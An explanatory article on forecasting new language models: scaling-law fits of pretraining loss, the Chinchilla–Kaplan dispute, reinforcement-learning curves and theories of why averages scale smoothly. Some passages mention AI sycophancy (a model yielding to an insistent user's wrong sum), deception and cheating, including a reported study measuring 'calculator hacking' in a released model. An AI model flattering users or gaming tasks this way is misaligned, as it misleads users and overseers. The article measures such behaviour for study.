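# How well the training loss, capabilities and behaviour of new AI models can be predicted

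## What are researchers predicting when they predict a new model?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text will continue. Chatbots and coding assistants run on these models, and companies regularly release new ones. The largest training runs cost about $500 million in computing alone, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 assessment by more than 100 independent experts. A company about to spend that much wants to know what the new model will be like. Regulators want to know too, as do researchers who worry that it might deceive its users or help someone write malicious software.

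Machine learning researchers can often forecast accurately how well a new model will predict text on average. They are less accurate at forecasting which tasks it will be able to do, and a common view is that they are least accurate at forecasting how it will behave when it could act in more than one way. This ordering is the predictability gradient. Testing it requires care because "predicting the next model" can refer to several different exercises.

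### From raw text to a released product

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first main stage of training, developers run enormous numbers of tokens through the model over weeks or months. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token.

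The penalty used to make these adjustments is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates next-word prediction with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the next word is "all", the penalty is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it is "that", the penalty is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. The penalty is zero when the model gives the true token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

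Pretraining loss is the average of these penalties over a long stretch of text, so lower is better. For just the two cases above, the loss would be 1.67, the same as if the model had given the true token a probability of about 0.19 each time. To measure how well the model predicts new text, researchers calculate the loss on passages kept out of the training data.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but is not yet a good assistant. Post-training makes it a better one, and Jurafsky and Martin describe two steps in this process. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good responses. In preference alignment, people usually mark which of two responses is better, and training rewards the model for producing responses like it. Developers also reward correct answers in mathematics and programming, where software can check them. They then add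 search, filters and other tools, release the system, and keep updating it.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains in capability came largely from bigger pretraining runs, but gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used. A forecast of pretraining loss doesn't cover the effects of these later stages.

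### One imaginary model, three targets

Suppose a company plans a model called Wren. Before training starts, its engineers forecast that Wren's loss on a fixed collection of unseen text will be 1.80. When training ends, they measure 1.81. Loss is the easiest of the targets to state because it is one number, an average over perhaps millions of tokens, and no one has to judge whether an answer was good.

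The engineers also want to know whether Wren will be able to add three-digit numbers. They set it a thousand sums, such as 347 + 286, and count the correct answers. The share it gets right measures a downstream capability, meaning what a model can do on a specific task. The score depends on how the testers word the question and what tools they provide. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored about 33% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software problems, with a deliberately simple set-up. The best public set-up around the same model reached 62.2%. Anyone who forecasts a capability therefore has to specify which set-up they mean.

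Now suppose a user tells Wren that 347 + 286 is 623 and gets annoyed at being contradicted. Wren has just produced the right answer, 633, so it can do the sum, but it may still give way. How often it gives way over many such conversations measures a disposition, which is what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise. Dispositions include tendencies to flatter users, refuse requests, deceive users and cheat on tasks.

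Some researchers use the word "propensity" for the same thing. Informally, capabilities are what a system can do and propensities are what it tends to do, as *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) puts it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turn the contrast into mathematics. For a capability they use a standard model from the theory of testing, in which the chance of success on a task is

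σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the ability of whoever takes the test, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the chance rises, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves,

σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)),

and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. Success is now likely only while θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, $15 against $10 and $5. A reckless model fails by picking the long shot and an overcautious one by picking the sure thing, though both may be perfectly capable of the arithmetic.

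Dispositions are also hard to measure. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that the usual summary score depends heavily on the mixture of situations in the test. Wren might give way to 2% of polite users and 30% of angry ones, so its "rate of flattery" could be almost anything in between, depending on the mix of users tested. Loss has a milder form of this problem because it depends on the choice of text, but researchers can fix the text in advance and reuse it for every model. The situations that matter for a disposition are mostly ones that users will create after release.

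### The thesis of 2022

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, stated early and clearly that these targets differ in predictability. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argued that large models show a "paradoxical combination" of predictable loss on a broad range of text and unpredictable specific capabilities, inputs and outputs. They broke this thesis into four features of such models.

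One thing researchers predict is smooth general scaling, in which the loss falls along a regular curve as developers increase a model's size, data and computing power in the right proportions. A formula fitted to that curve is called a scaling law. Lower loss tends to go with better average performance across many tasks. Ganguli and colleagues thought this regularity was a large part of why companies were willing to pay for bigger models, because it made the return on their investment less uncertain.

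Specific capabilities, by contrast, can improve abruptly as models get larger. GPT-3, a family of OpenAI models, added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time in every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter version managed 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter version managed 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar jump on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score 25%. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. The paper compares this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a season's average. Researchers call such a sharp rise from near zero "emergence", and they dispute how much of it is real.

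The remaining two features are open-ended inputs and open-ended outputs. Because a model accepts any input, whole areas of competence can go unnoticed until somebody tries them. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found ways to make it discuss any topic. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of criminal defendants and had them predict who would reoffend, a use the researchers oppose. The largest model was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring system, and it showed similar or worse racial bias. In an example of open-ended output, the researchers asked an assistant to tell them something offensive, and it replied with a list of offences by other AI systems and got some of the details wrong.

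Ganguli and colleagues' thesis is narrower than the predictability gradient, because they grouped capabilities, inputs and outputs together as unpredictable and did not rank behaviour as less predictable than capabilities. One of their own measurements even fits poorly with such a ranking: the toxicity of their models' text (how rude or disrespectful it was) rose smoothly with model size. The claim that dispositions are the hardest to predict therefore needs separate evidence.

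The paper is best read as a historical starting point, because its examples are models from a time when adding three-digit numbers was an achievement. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The paper's general idea has held up better than its examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that aggregate improvement is predictable but that it is difficult to predict when specific capabilities will appear. The 2026 edition repeats this point, but notes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the jumps in capability are. It also describes current abilities as "jagged", because the same systems excel on difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks.

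### Before training, before release, and by date

Forecasts also differ in what information the forecaster has. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that tries to establish the field, sorts them by how far ahead they look, whether they concern single cases or aggregates, and whether the system exists yet. In practice, three situations are common, and people often fail to distinguish them.

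A developer may know only a new model's planned size, data and computing power when making a prediction. For example, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from smaller models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results from it. The company also forecast the share of certain programming problems that GPT-4 would solve, but conceded that some other capabilities remained hard to predict.

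A few months later, the same developer has a finished model that the public has not yet used, and does not know how often it will do something rare or unwanted once millions of people are talking to it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI estimated this by taking real conversations with an earlier model, cutting each one off after a user's message, and having the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted the misbehaviour in those replies, and the researchers used the count as their forecast.

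Other forecasters predict how good the best available model will be by some date, rather than how good a particular model will be. Pimpale and colleagues used release dates to predict a general rating of model quality, then used that rating to predict test scores. Early in 2025 they forecast that by January 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of SWE-Bench Verified with a carefully tuned set-up and 54% with a plain one. Release dates stand in for better algorithms and more computing power, though the researchers acknowledge that dates don't cause improvement themselves. Dates are practical to use because they are public, whereas companies rarely disclose how much computing power they used.

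Confusing these situations can make the drop in predictability from loss to behaviour look steeper or shallower than it is. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from a series of smaller models built by the same methods. A commentator who failed to foresee that a released model would flatter its users had no comparable evidence, so the contrast between them reflects the difference in information as well as the difference in target. It is just as easy to overestimate how predictable behaviour is. Williams and colleagues could run the finished model as often as they liked, so their results cannot establish that anyone could have predicted its dispositions from the training plan.

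### Keeping score

The simplest measure of a forecast is its absolute error, the distance between the predicted and the actual value. If the engineers predict that Wren will get 70% of its sums right and it gets 78%, they are off by 8 percentage points. Pimpale and colleagues report a similar measure, the root-mean-square error, which squares the errors before averaging them so that large ones count for more. When they tested their methods on past models, the best had an error of about 8 points, and the one they went on to use had an error of between 9 and 10.

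Absolute error is misleading for rare events. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in a form of cheating they call calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual figure was 35.2. The forecast missed by only about 0.03 percentage points, but the actual rate was about 21 times the predicted one. The researchers therefore divide the larger rate by the smaller, so that a forecast of twice the true rate and a forecast of half the true rate both count as an error of 2×.

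Forecasters answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether any model will pass a given test by June, with a probability. Their answers are usually graded by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Even the best possible forecaster may not average 0. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time, for which that forecaster would average 0.21. A poor score can therefore mean that the forecaster was ignorant or that the event was partly a matter of chance.

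These numbers mean little without something to compare them with. Weather forecasters have long checked their methods against the rule that tomorrow will be like today. AI researchers can use a similar no-change baseline, which predicts that a rate will stay where it was in the previous model. If Wren's predecessor gave way to 10% of insistent users and Wren gives way to 11%, a forecast of 12% is off by only one percentage point, but so is the baseline. Williams and colleagues included this baseline in their study. Averaged over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour that they tracked in GPT-5.4, their simulation did not score better than the baseline, partly because many of the rates had barely changed since GPT-5.2.

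## How accurately can pretraining loss be forecast?

In one well-documented case, developers forecast the final loss of a large training run to within 0.2% using only much smaller models. Other researchers using similar methods have drawn wrong conclusions, including one about model size that influenced GPT-3 and several later models. A forecast's accuracy depends mainly on how carefully the developers train the small models and how closely the large model's training resembles theirs.

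### From small models to a curve

A team that wants to forecast loss starts with a recipe, which specifies the model's design, the mixture of training text, and rules for adjusting other settings as models get bigger. The team uses this recipe to train a series of small models, varying the number of parameters and the amount of text. It also has to tune each model by trying different hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust. Two important ones are the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, and the batch size, which is how much text the model processes before each update.

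The team then measures every model's loss on the same unseen text, fits a curve to the results and extends it to the size of the planned model. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that developers can test the curve by leaving some of the small runs out of the fit and checking whether the curve predicts their losses.

The most widely used curve comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their losses:

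loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, which still could not predict with certainty what a writer will put next. It should therefore match the inherent unpredictability of the text. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, N, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens, D. These two terms shrink as N and D grow, respectively, at rates set by the exponents a and b.

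The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which is the size of Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 4,870, so the parameter term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. Raising 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 gives about 2,520, so the data term is 410.7/2,520, or 0.163. The predicted loss is therefore

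1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

The formula also helps developers decide how to divide a fixed amount of computation between parameters and training text. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so Chinchilla needed about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher needed nearly as many, about 5.0 × 10²³, but it had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99, for Gopher. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's extra parameters lower the predicted loss by 0.03, but its smaller amount of training text raises it by 0.09. As the formula implied, Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile, a large public text collection.

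Leaving out the floor, E, can make a forecast much less accurate. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tests this on Pythia, a public family of models, by fitting curves to the five smallest models and extending them to the larger ones. A curve with no floor keeps falling at the same rate, and its prediction for the 12-billion-parameter model's loss was 0.50 too low. Adding a floor reduced the average error on one test from 22% to 6% for models trained on the standard version of the data, and to 10% for models trained on the version without duplicates.

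### How close have forecasts come?

For GPT-4, OpenAI used a simpler curve that depends only on computing power, C:

loss = aC^b + c.

Here c is the floor and b is negative, so the loss falls as C grows. OpenAI measured loss on its internal computer code, which was not in the training data. GPT-4 was trained with at least 10,000 times the computing power of the small models, and its loss fell almost exactly on the fitted curve in the published plot. But OpenAI did not state the size of the error or disclose GPT-4's size and computing power, so outsiders cannot verify much of this success.

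Marin Community has openly released the Delphi family of models. The model card for one of them, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, describes a forecast that the team registered in advance for the final loss of the largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and used 1/300 of the computing power of the training run.

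Percentage errors can make a loss forecast look better than it is, because the floor makes up so much of the total loss. Comparing Delphi's forecast with one of no improvement gives a rough idea of how much this matters. According to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with 20 tokens per parameter, a 300-fold increase in training compute, to 10²³ operations, lowers the loss from about 2.45 to 2.01. The no-improvement forecast would be off by about 22%, more than a hundred times Delphi's error, so Delphi's forecast was impressive even by this stricter standard.

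Forecast accuracy also depends on the choice of formula. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods on seven of the larger Delphi runs. The Delphi team's forecasts were off by 0.018 on average, while Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, fitted to the 81 smaller runs, was off by 0.149. A general-purpose statistical model that learned to correct the formula's errors reduced the average error to 0.009. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which the effects of model size and data interact, and tests it on 112 expensive runs from another public collection. Its average error was 0.6%, about a quarter of that from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

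Those two comparisons came after the runs had finished, so the researchers could look for a method that would have worked. Forecasts made beforehand, such as Delphi's, are more convincing. *Predict before you train* (2026) provides another example, from outside language. It fitted a curve to small models of particle collisions and then trained five larger ones. Its forecasts missed by 0.26% on average and by 0.66% at worst.

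### The dispute over model size

Developers also use scaling laws to decide how large a model to build and how much text to train it on, but a major early result was wrong. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) concluded that a developer with ten times as much computing power should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. With a thousand times as much computing power, the model would be 166 times larger under the first rule and 32 times larger under the second.

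The earlier rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, many of which were trained on only about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two rules by training one model according to each, using 10²¹ operations for each model. The model that followed their rule had 2.8 billion parameters and reached a lower loss than the one that followed the earlier rule, which had 4.7 billion.

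Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their results differed from those of Kaplan and colleagues because of the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate as training proceeds, but Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so shorter runs ended before the rate had come down. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the Kaplan result, then corrected its set-up one step at a time, tracking the exponent that relates the best model size to computing power. An exponent of 0.5 means that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, and a higher one means that model size should grow faster.

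| Set-up in Porian and colleagues' experiments | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
| Also counting the computing cost of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The schedule made little difference, and the final correction worked without it. The errors that mattered distorted the results for small models most. Ignoring the last layer understated the compute used by the larger models in the experiments by about 10%, and by the smallest by about 90%. Kaplan and colleagues had also made warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs, so long that small models often reached their best stopping point before it ended. Their batches were so large that small models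 received only a few hundred updates.

Pearce and Song reached a compatible conclusion by simulation in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024). They used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to simulate results for 20 models in the size range that Kaplan and colleagues had studied. They then counted parameters as Kaplan and colleagues had, leaving out the embeddings, the parameters that represent the vocabulary. The simulated data gave an exponent close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had reported after adjusting for batch size. The same law could therefore produce both results, depending on which model sizes researchers studied and how they counted parameters.

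These mistakes were hard to see in the loss. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, the curve of lowest loss against computing power looked almost the same in the flawed and corrected set-ups, because overestimating the small models' loss happened to cancel out underestimating the computing power used to train them. But only the curve from the tuned models extrapolated well. It correctly predicted the loss of a 901-million-parameter model trained with more computing power.

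Hoffmann and colleagues' constants are also disputed. For a 67-billion-parameter model, one of their methods gave an ideal training set of 1.7 trillion tokens, while another, which uses the formula above, gave 4.1 trillion. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues partly reconstructed the original data and challenged both the published constants and their confidence intervals. However, other teams have reproduced the main recommendation that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

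### How small errors grow

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models can be informative, but that researchers have tuned them too little. They fitted curves to models with between 4 million and 34 million parameters and tested the curves on a model with 268 million, varying how many hyperparameter configurations they tried at each size. With 4 configurations, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to estimate one. With 64, a curve appeared but extrapolated poorly. They needed 256 to get an accurate law.

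Small models need a thorough search because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of configurations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A team that tries only a few configurations will probably miss the good ones for its smallest models and then mistake the effect of bad tuning for an effect of size. A thorough search is feasible at this scale because a single run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

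Lourie and colleagues found that how they counted parameters hardly mattered, and that lowering the learning rate during training cut the squared error of their forecast by 98%. Some of these findings seem to contradict Porian and colleagues', but Porian and colleagues were mainly estimating how to divide computing power between model size and training text, whereas Lourie and colleagues measured how well a curve predicts loss. A detail that is crucial for one purpose may be unimportant for the other.

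Even with good tuning, a fitted curve can be extrapolated only so far. When Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to independent samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but drifted apart beyond it, because they implied very different floors. Small models' losses are so far above the floor that they give little information about where it lies. The researchers conclude that small experiments are useful for comparing designs at nearby sizes, but developers should not simply choose the design with the lowest extrapolated loss.

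Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found the same weakness in four real collections of training runs, including Delphi's. They searched for curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit, then extended them to 300 times the largest amount of computing power in the data. The highest and lowest estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the collection.

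Much of the discrepancy between this result and Delphi's 0.2% error over a similar distance comes from the choice of units. Loss falls so slowly at large scales that a small error in loss corresponds to a large error in computing power. According to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, increasing training compute from 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations lowers the loss only from 2.01 to 1.92. A forecast that is 5% too high could therefore lead a company to think it needs ten times as much computing power as it does. Delphi's forecast was also far more accurate than the standard formula fitted to the team's runs, so the forecast's success is not evidence that the standard formula works well.

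Teams can reduce the ambiguity by varying the number of tokens per parameter across their small runs. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, the two shrinking terms in the formula fall together, and the fit cannot separate them. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) addresses this problem. The error bars that standard software provides assume that the formula is correct. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi show in *Conformalized Scaling Laws* that these error bars are too narrow once the forecast goes beyond the range of the data.

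### The conditions for success

The successful forecasts were for models that differed from their predecessors in little besides scale. OpenAI trained its small models with the same methodology as GPT-4, and the Delphi models share one recipe and one mixture of text. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* points out that a change in the data or optimization can change the curve itself. A company that switches to a new mixture of text therefore has to train and tune a new set of small models before it can rely on a forecast again. Within a fixed recipe, loss is easier to forecast because it is an average over a great many predictions, which makes it steadier than most things people want to know about a model.

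Outsiders often cannot tell whether a published law met these conditions. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which gave a quantified law. Only 28 described how they had fitted the curve, and only 19 provided their analysis code. Most of the papers studied models with fewer than a billion parameters. Li and colleagues also found no consensus on how far researchers can extend a scaling law before it becomes unreliable.

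### Is reinforcement learning as predictable?

The part of post-training that rewards correct answers is a form of reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to do for this stage what scaling laws had done for pretraining. Their target was the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a set of 1,000 problems kept out of training. Unlike loss, it has an upper limit, so they used an S-shaped curve:

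pass rate = S + (K − S) / (1 + (M/C)^g).

S is the starting pass rate, K is the ceiling it approaches, and C is the computing power spent. M is the value of C at which the model has made half its possible gain, and g sets how steep the curve is. Suppose Wren, the imaginary model, starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, M is 10,000 hours of work by one graphics processor (GPU), and g is 1. Wren would reach 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 47% after 20,000 and 52% after 40,000.

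In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and its extrapolation closely matched the later results. With a larger model, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and successfully extrapolated to 45,000.

The ceiling, K, depended heavily on the recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better early in training had lower ceilings than others, so picking the early leader would have been a mistake. Other recipes became unstable as training continued, and a curve fitted to the stable part of such a run is of little use.

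These results are encouraging, but they are a much weaker test than the pretraining forecasts. Khatri and colleagues predicted the later part of a run from its earlier part, with the same model and training problems, whereas OpenAI and the Delphi team predicted a large model's loss from separate, smaller models. The reinforcement learning forecasts also extrapolated to only two to three times the computing power, compared with 300 times for Delphi and at least 10,000 times for GPT-4.

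*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows a similar limit. Both the S-shaped curve and a simpler one fitted the existing data almost perfectly. Their forecasts were highly reliable for mathematics up to twice the computing power, but varied more for programming and planning, where training was noisier. The researchers also note that most runs end long before the pass rate levels off, which leaves little evidence about its maximum. Companies increase computing power by much more than these studies have tested. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI increased its computing power for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

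## Why is an average easier to forecast than its parts?

An average such as pretraining loss is steadier than its parts because their individual ups and downs partly cancel. Variation that the parts share remains in the average, so averaging over many tokens does not guarantee a good forecast.

### What averaging removes

Suppose a model could learn 10,000 skills, each with a probability of one half. A skill scores 1 if the model learns it and 0 if it does not. The best forecast for a single skill is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5. That is also the standard deviation, a measure of how far outcomes typically fall from their expected value. If the skills are independent, the standard deviation of their average score is 0.5/√10,000, or 0.005. A forecaster who predicts that the model will learn half the skills will usually be right to within one percentage point, even without knowing which skills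 it will learn.

Now suppose that any two skills turn out the same way 55% of the time instead of 50%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.1. For n skills with correlation ρ, the variance of the average (the square of its standard deviation) is

0.25 × [(1 − ρ)/n + ρ].

Only the term divided by n shrinks as the number of skills grows, so averaging cannot bring the total below the ρ term.

| Correlation between skills | Standard deviation, 10,000 skills | Standard deviation, 1,000,000 skills |
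|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.158 | 0.158 |

If every pair of skills has a correlation of 0.1, the average of 10,000 skills is no steadier than the average of ten independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.001, which would be hard to notice in any one pair, makes the forecaster's typical error more than three times as large as it would be if the skills were independent.

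In real training, a badly chosen learning rate or a new mixture of text affects the loss on many tokens at once. Developers limit this shared variation by keeping the training recipe fixed, as the Delphi team did. Scale also changes the loss on most tokens together, but a fitted curve can account for that. Averaging then cancels much of the remaining variation.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) gives a small example. The researchers took a 1.6-billion-parameter model that was 90% of the way through training and finished the run three times, with different text each time. The model's average score over ten tests was 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, while its scores on one of those tests, a set of common-sense questions, ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. The three runs had most of their training in common, so they show how well averaging works when there is little variation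 that raises or lowers all the test scores together.

Some evidence supports treating a skill as the toss of a coin. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models of the same size from different random seeds, which set the arbitrary choices made during training. On some tasks the models fell into two distinct groups, one that did well and one that did badly.

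### The quantization model

An average is steady because its errors cancel out, but this doesn't explain why loss falls along such a regular curve as models grow. The shrinking terms in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, A/N^a and B/D^b, are power laws, meaning each is proportional to a fixed power of model size (N) or data (D). *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way for abrupt gains to add up to a power-law curve.

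"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that predicting text takes a great many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which it calls quanta, and that a model either has a given quantum or lacks it. It also assumes that models learn the most useful quanta first, and that usefulness follows a power law in which the kth most useful quantum helps with a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

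The arithmetic is simplest when α is 1. The top quantum then helps with 61% of tokens, the next with 15%, and the hundredth with only 0.006%. Suppose that the penalty on a token is 3 if the model lacks the relevant quantum and 1 if it has it. When the model learns the hundredth quantum, the penalty on the tokens that need it drops abruptly from 3 to 1, but the average loss falls by only 0.00012. After n quanta, the average is roughly

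1 + 1.2/n.

The loss above the floor of 1 is therefore about 0.012 after 100 quanta and 0.006 after 200. For other values of α, it is proportional to 1/n^α.

Michaud and colleagues relate the number of quanta to the size of the model and its training set. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model with twice as many parameters can hold twice as many quanta, and the loss above the floor falls as 1/N^α, where N is the number of parameters. If learning a quantum takes a fixed number of examples that use it, rarer quanta require more text, and the loss falls as 1/D^(α/(α+1)), where D is the amount of training text. The exponent for model size therefore determines the exponent for data. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent for model size, 0.34, implies 0.34/1.34, or about 0.25, for data, and they measured 0.28. This agreement only mildly supports the quanta model, because Hoffmann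 and colleagues' constants are disputed.

This account involves no randomness, unlike the coin tosses. The curve is smooth because each step is tiny and the steps come at different scales. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast a particular skill if they knew how often that skill helps predict the training text.

### Testing it on toy problems and real text

Michaud and colleagues first built a dataset of 500 small puzzles that satisfies their assumptions. In each puzzle, a network had to say whether the sum of three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law, so some appeared far more often than others. The networks mastered individual puzzles suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, while their average loss fell along a smooth power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not that models learn language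 this way.

For language, they recorded the Pythia models' loss on about 10 million separate tokens. The loss on a few tokens fell abruptly at one model size, but on most it fell at several. The researchers call the latter tokens polygenic, a term from genetics, on the theory that several quanta contribute to each. This explanation reconciles the hypothesis with gradual improvement but also makes it harder to refute, because a token that improves gradually might depend on many quanta or on none.

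They also tried to identify individual quanta. They grouped 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well, putting two tokens together if changing the model's parameters would affect its predictions of both in a similar way. One group consisted of tokens that continue a numbered sequence. If the groups are quanta, their sizes should follow a power law with an exponent of about −1.08, because the models' loss fell with an exponent of 0.083. The measured exponent was −1.24, and the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. An exponent of −1.24 implies an α of 0.24, nearly three times the expected 0.083. The test is therefore too imprecise to lend the theory much support.

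*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that the groups often do not match skills that people can interpret, and that the theory treats skills as independent. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that quanta might depend on one another, and thought their riskiest assumption was probably that everything models learn is discrete. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. If skills depend on one another in this way, a model that fails to learn a basic skill may also miss many others, and averaging would not remove the resulting forecasting error.

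### A theory based on the shape of the data

A power law can also arise without separate skills. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, assume that a network represents its inputs as points on a d-dimensional surface, or manifold, where nearby points need similar predictions. The network in effect divides this surface into small regions and uses a simple approximation within each one. With more parameters, it can make the regions smaller.

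If each region has width s, covering the surface takes about 1/s^d regions, and the number of parameters, N, has to grow at the same rate. With a straight-line approximation, the error in each region is proportional to s², and the loss above the floor is proportional to the square of that error, s⁴. Replacing s with N^(−1/d) gives

loss above the floor ∝ 1/N^(4/d).

This explains why improvement is so slow. On a surface with 50 dimensions, halving the width of the regions takes 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) times as many parameters. It also explains why the improvement is smooth, since even an enormous increase in the number of parameters narrows the regions only modestly.

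The theory worked well in controlled experiments, where Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate other networks and could choose the number of dimensions. It was less successful for language. Kaplan and colleagues had measured an exponent of 0.076, which implies about 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 inside a GPT-type model. This doesn't contradict the theory, because they had argued that 4/d is strictly a lower limit on the exponent, but it leaves the actual value unexplained. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) later applied the same reasoning to the amount of training data.

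### What evidence separates the theories?

Both theories predict a power law for the average, so even a perfect fit to the average cannot show which is right. But if a model is learning discrete quanta, its predictions of some individual tokens should improve in sudden steps, whereas ever finer approximation suggests gradual improvement.

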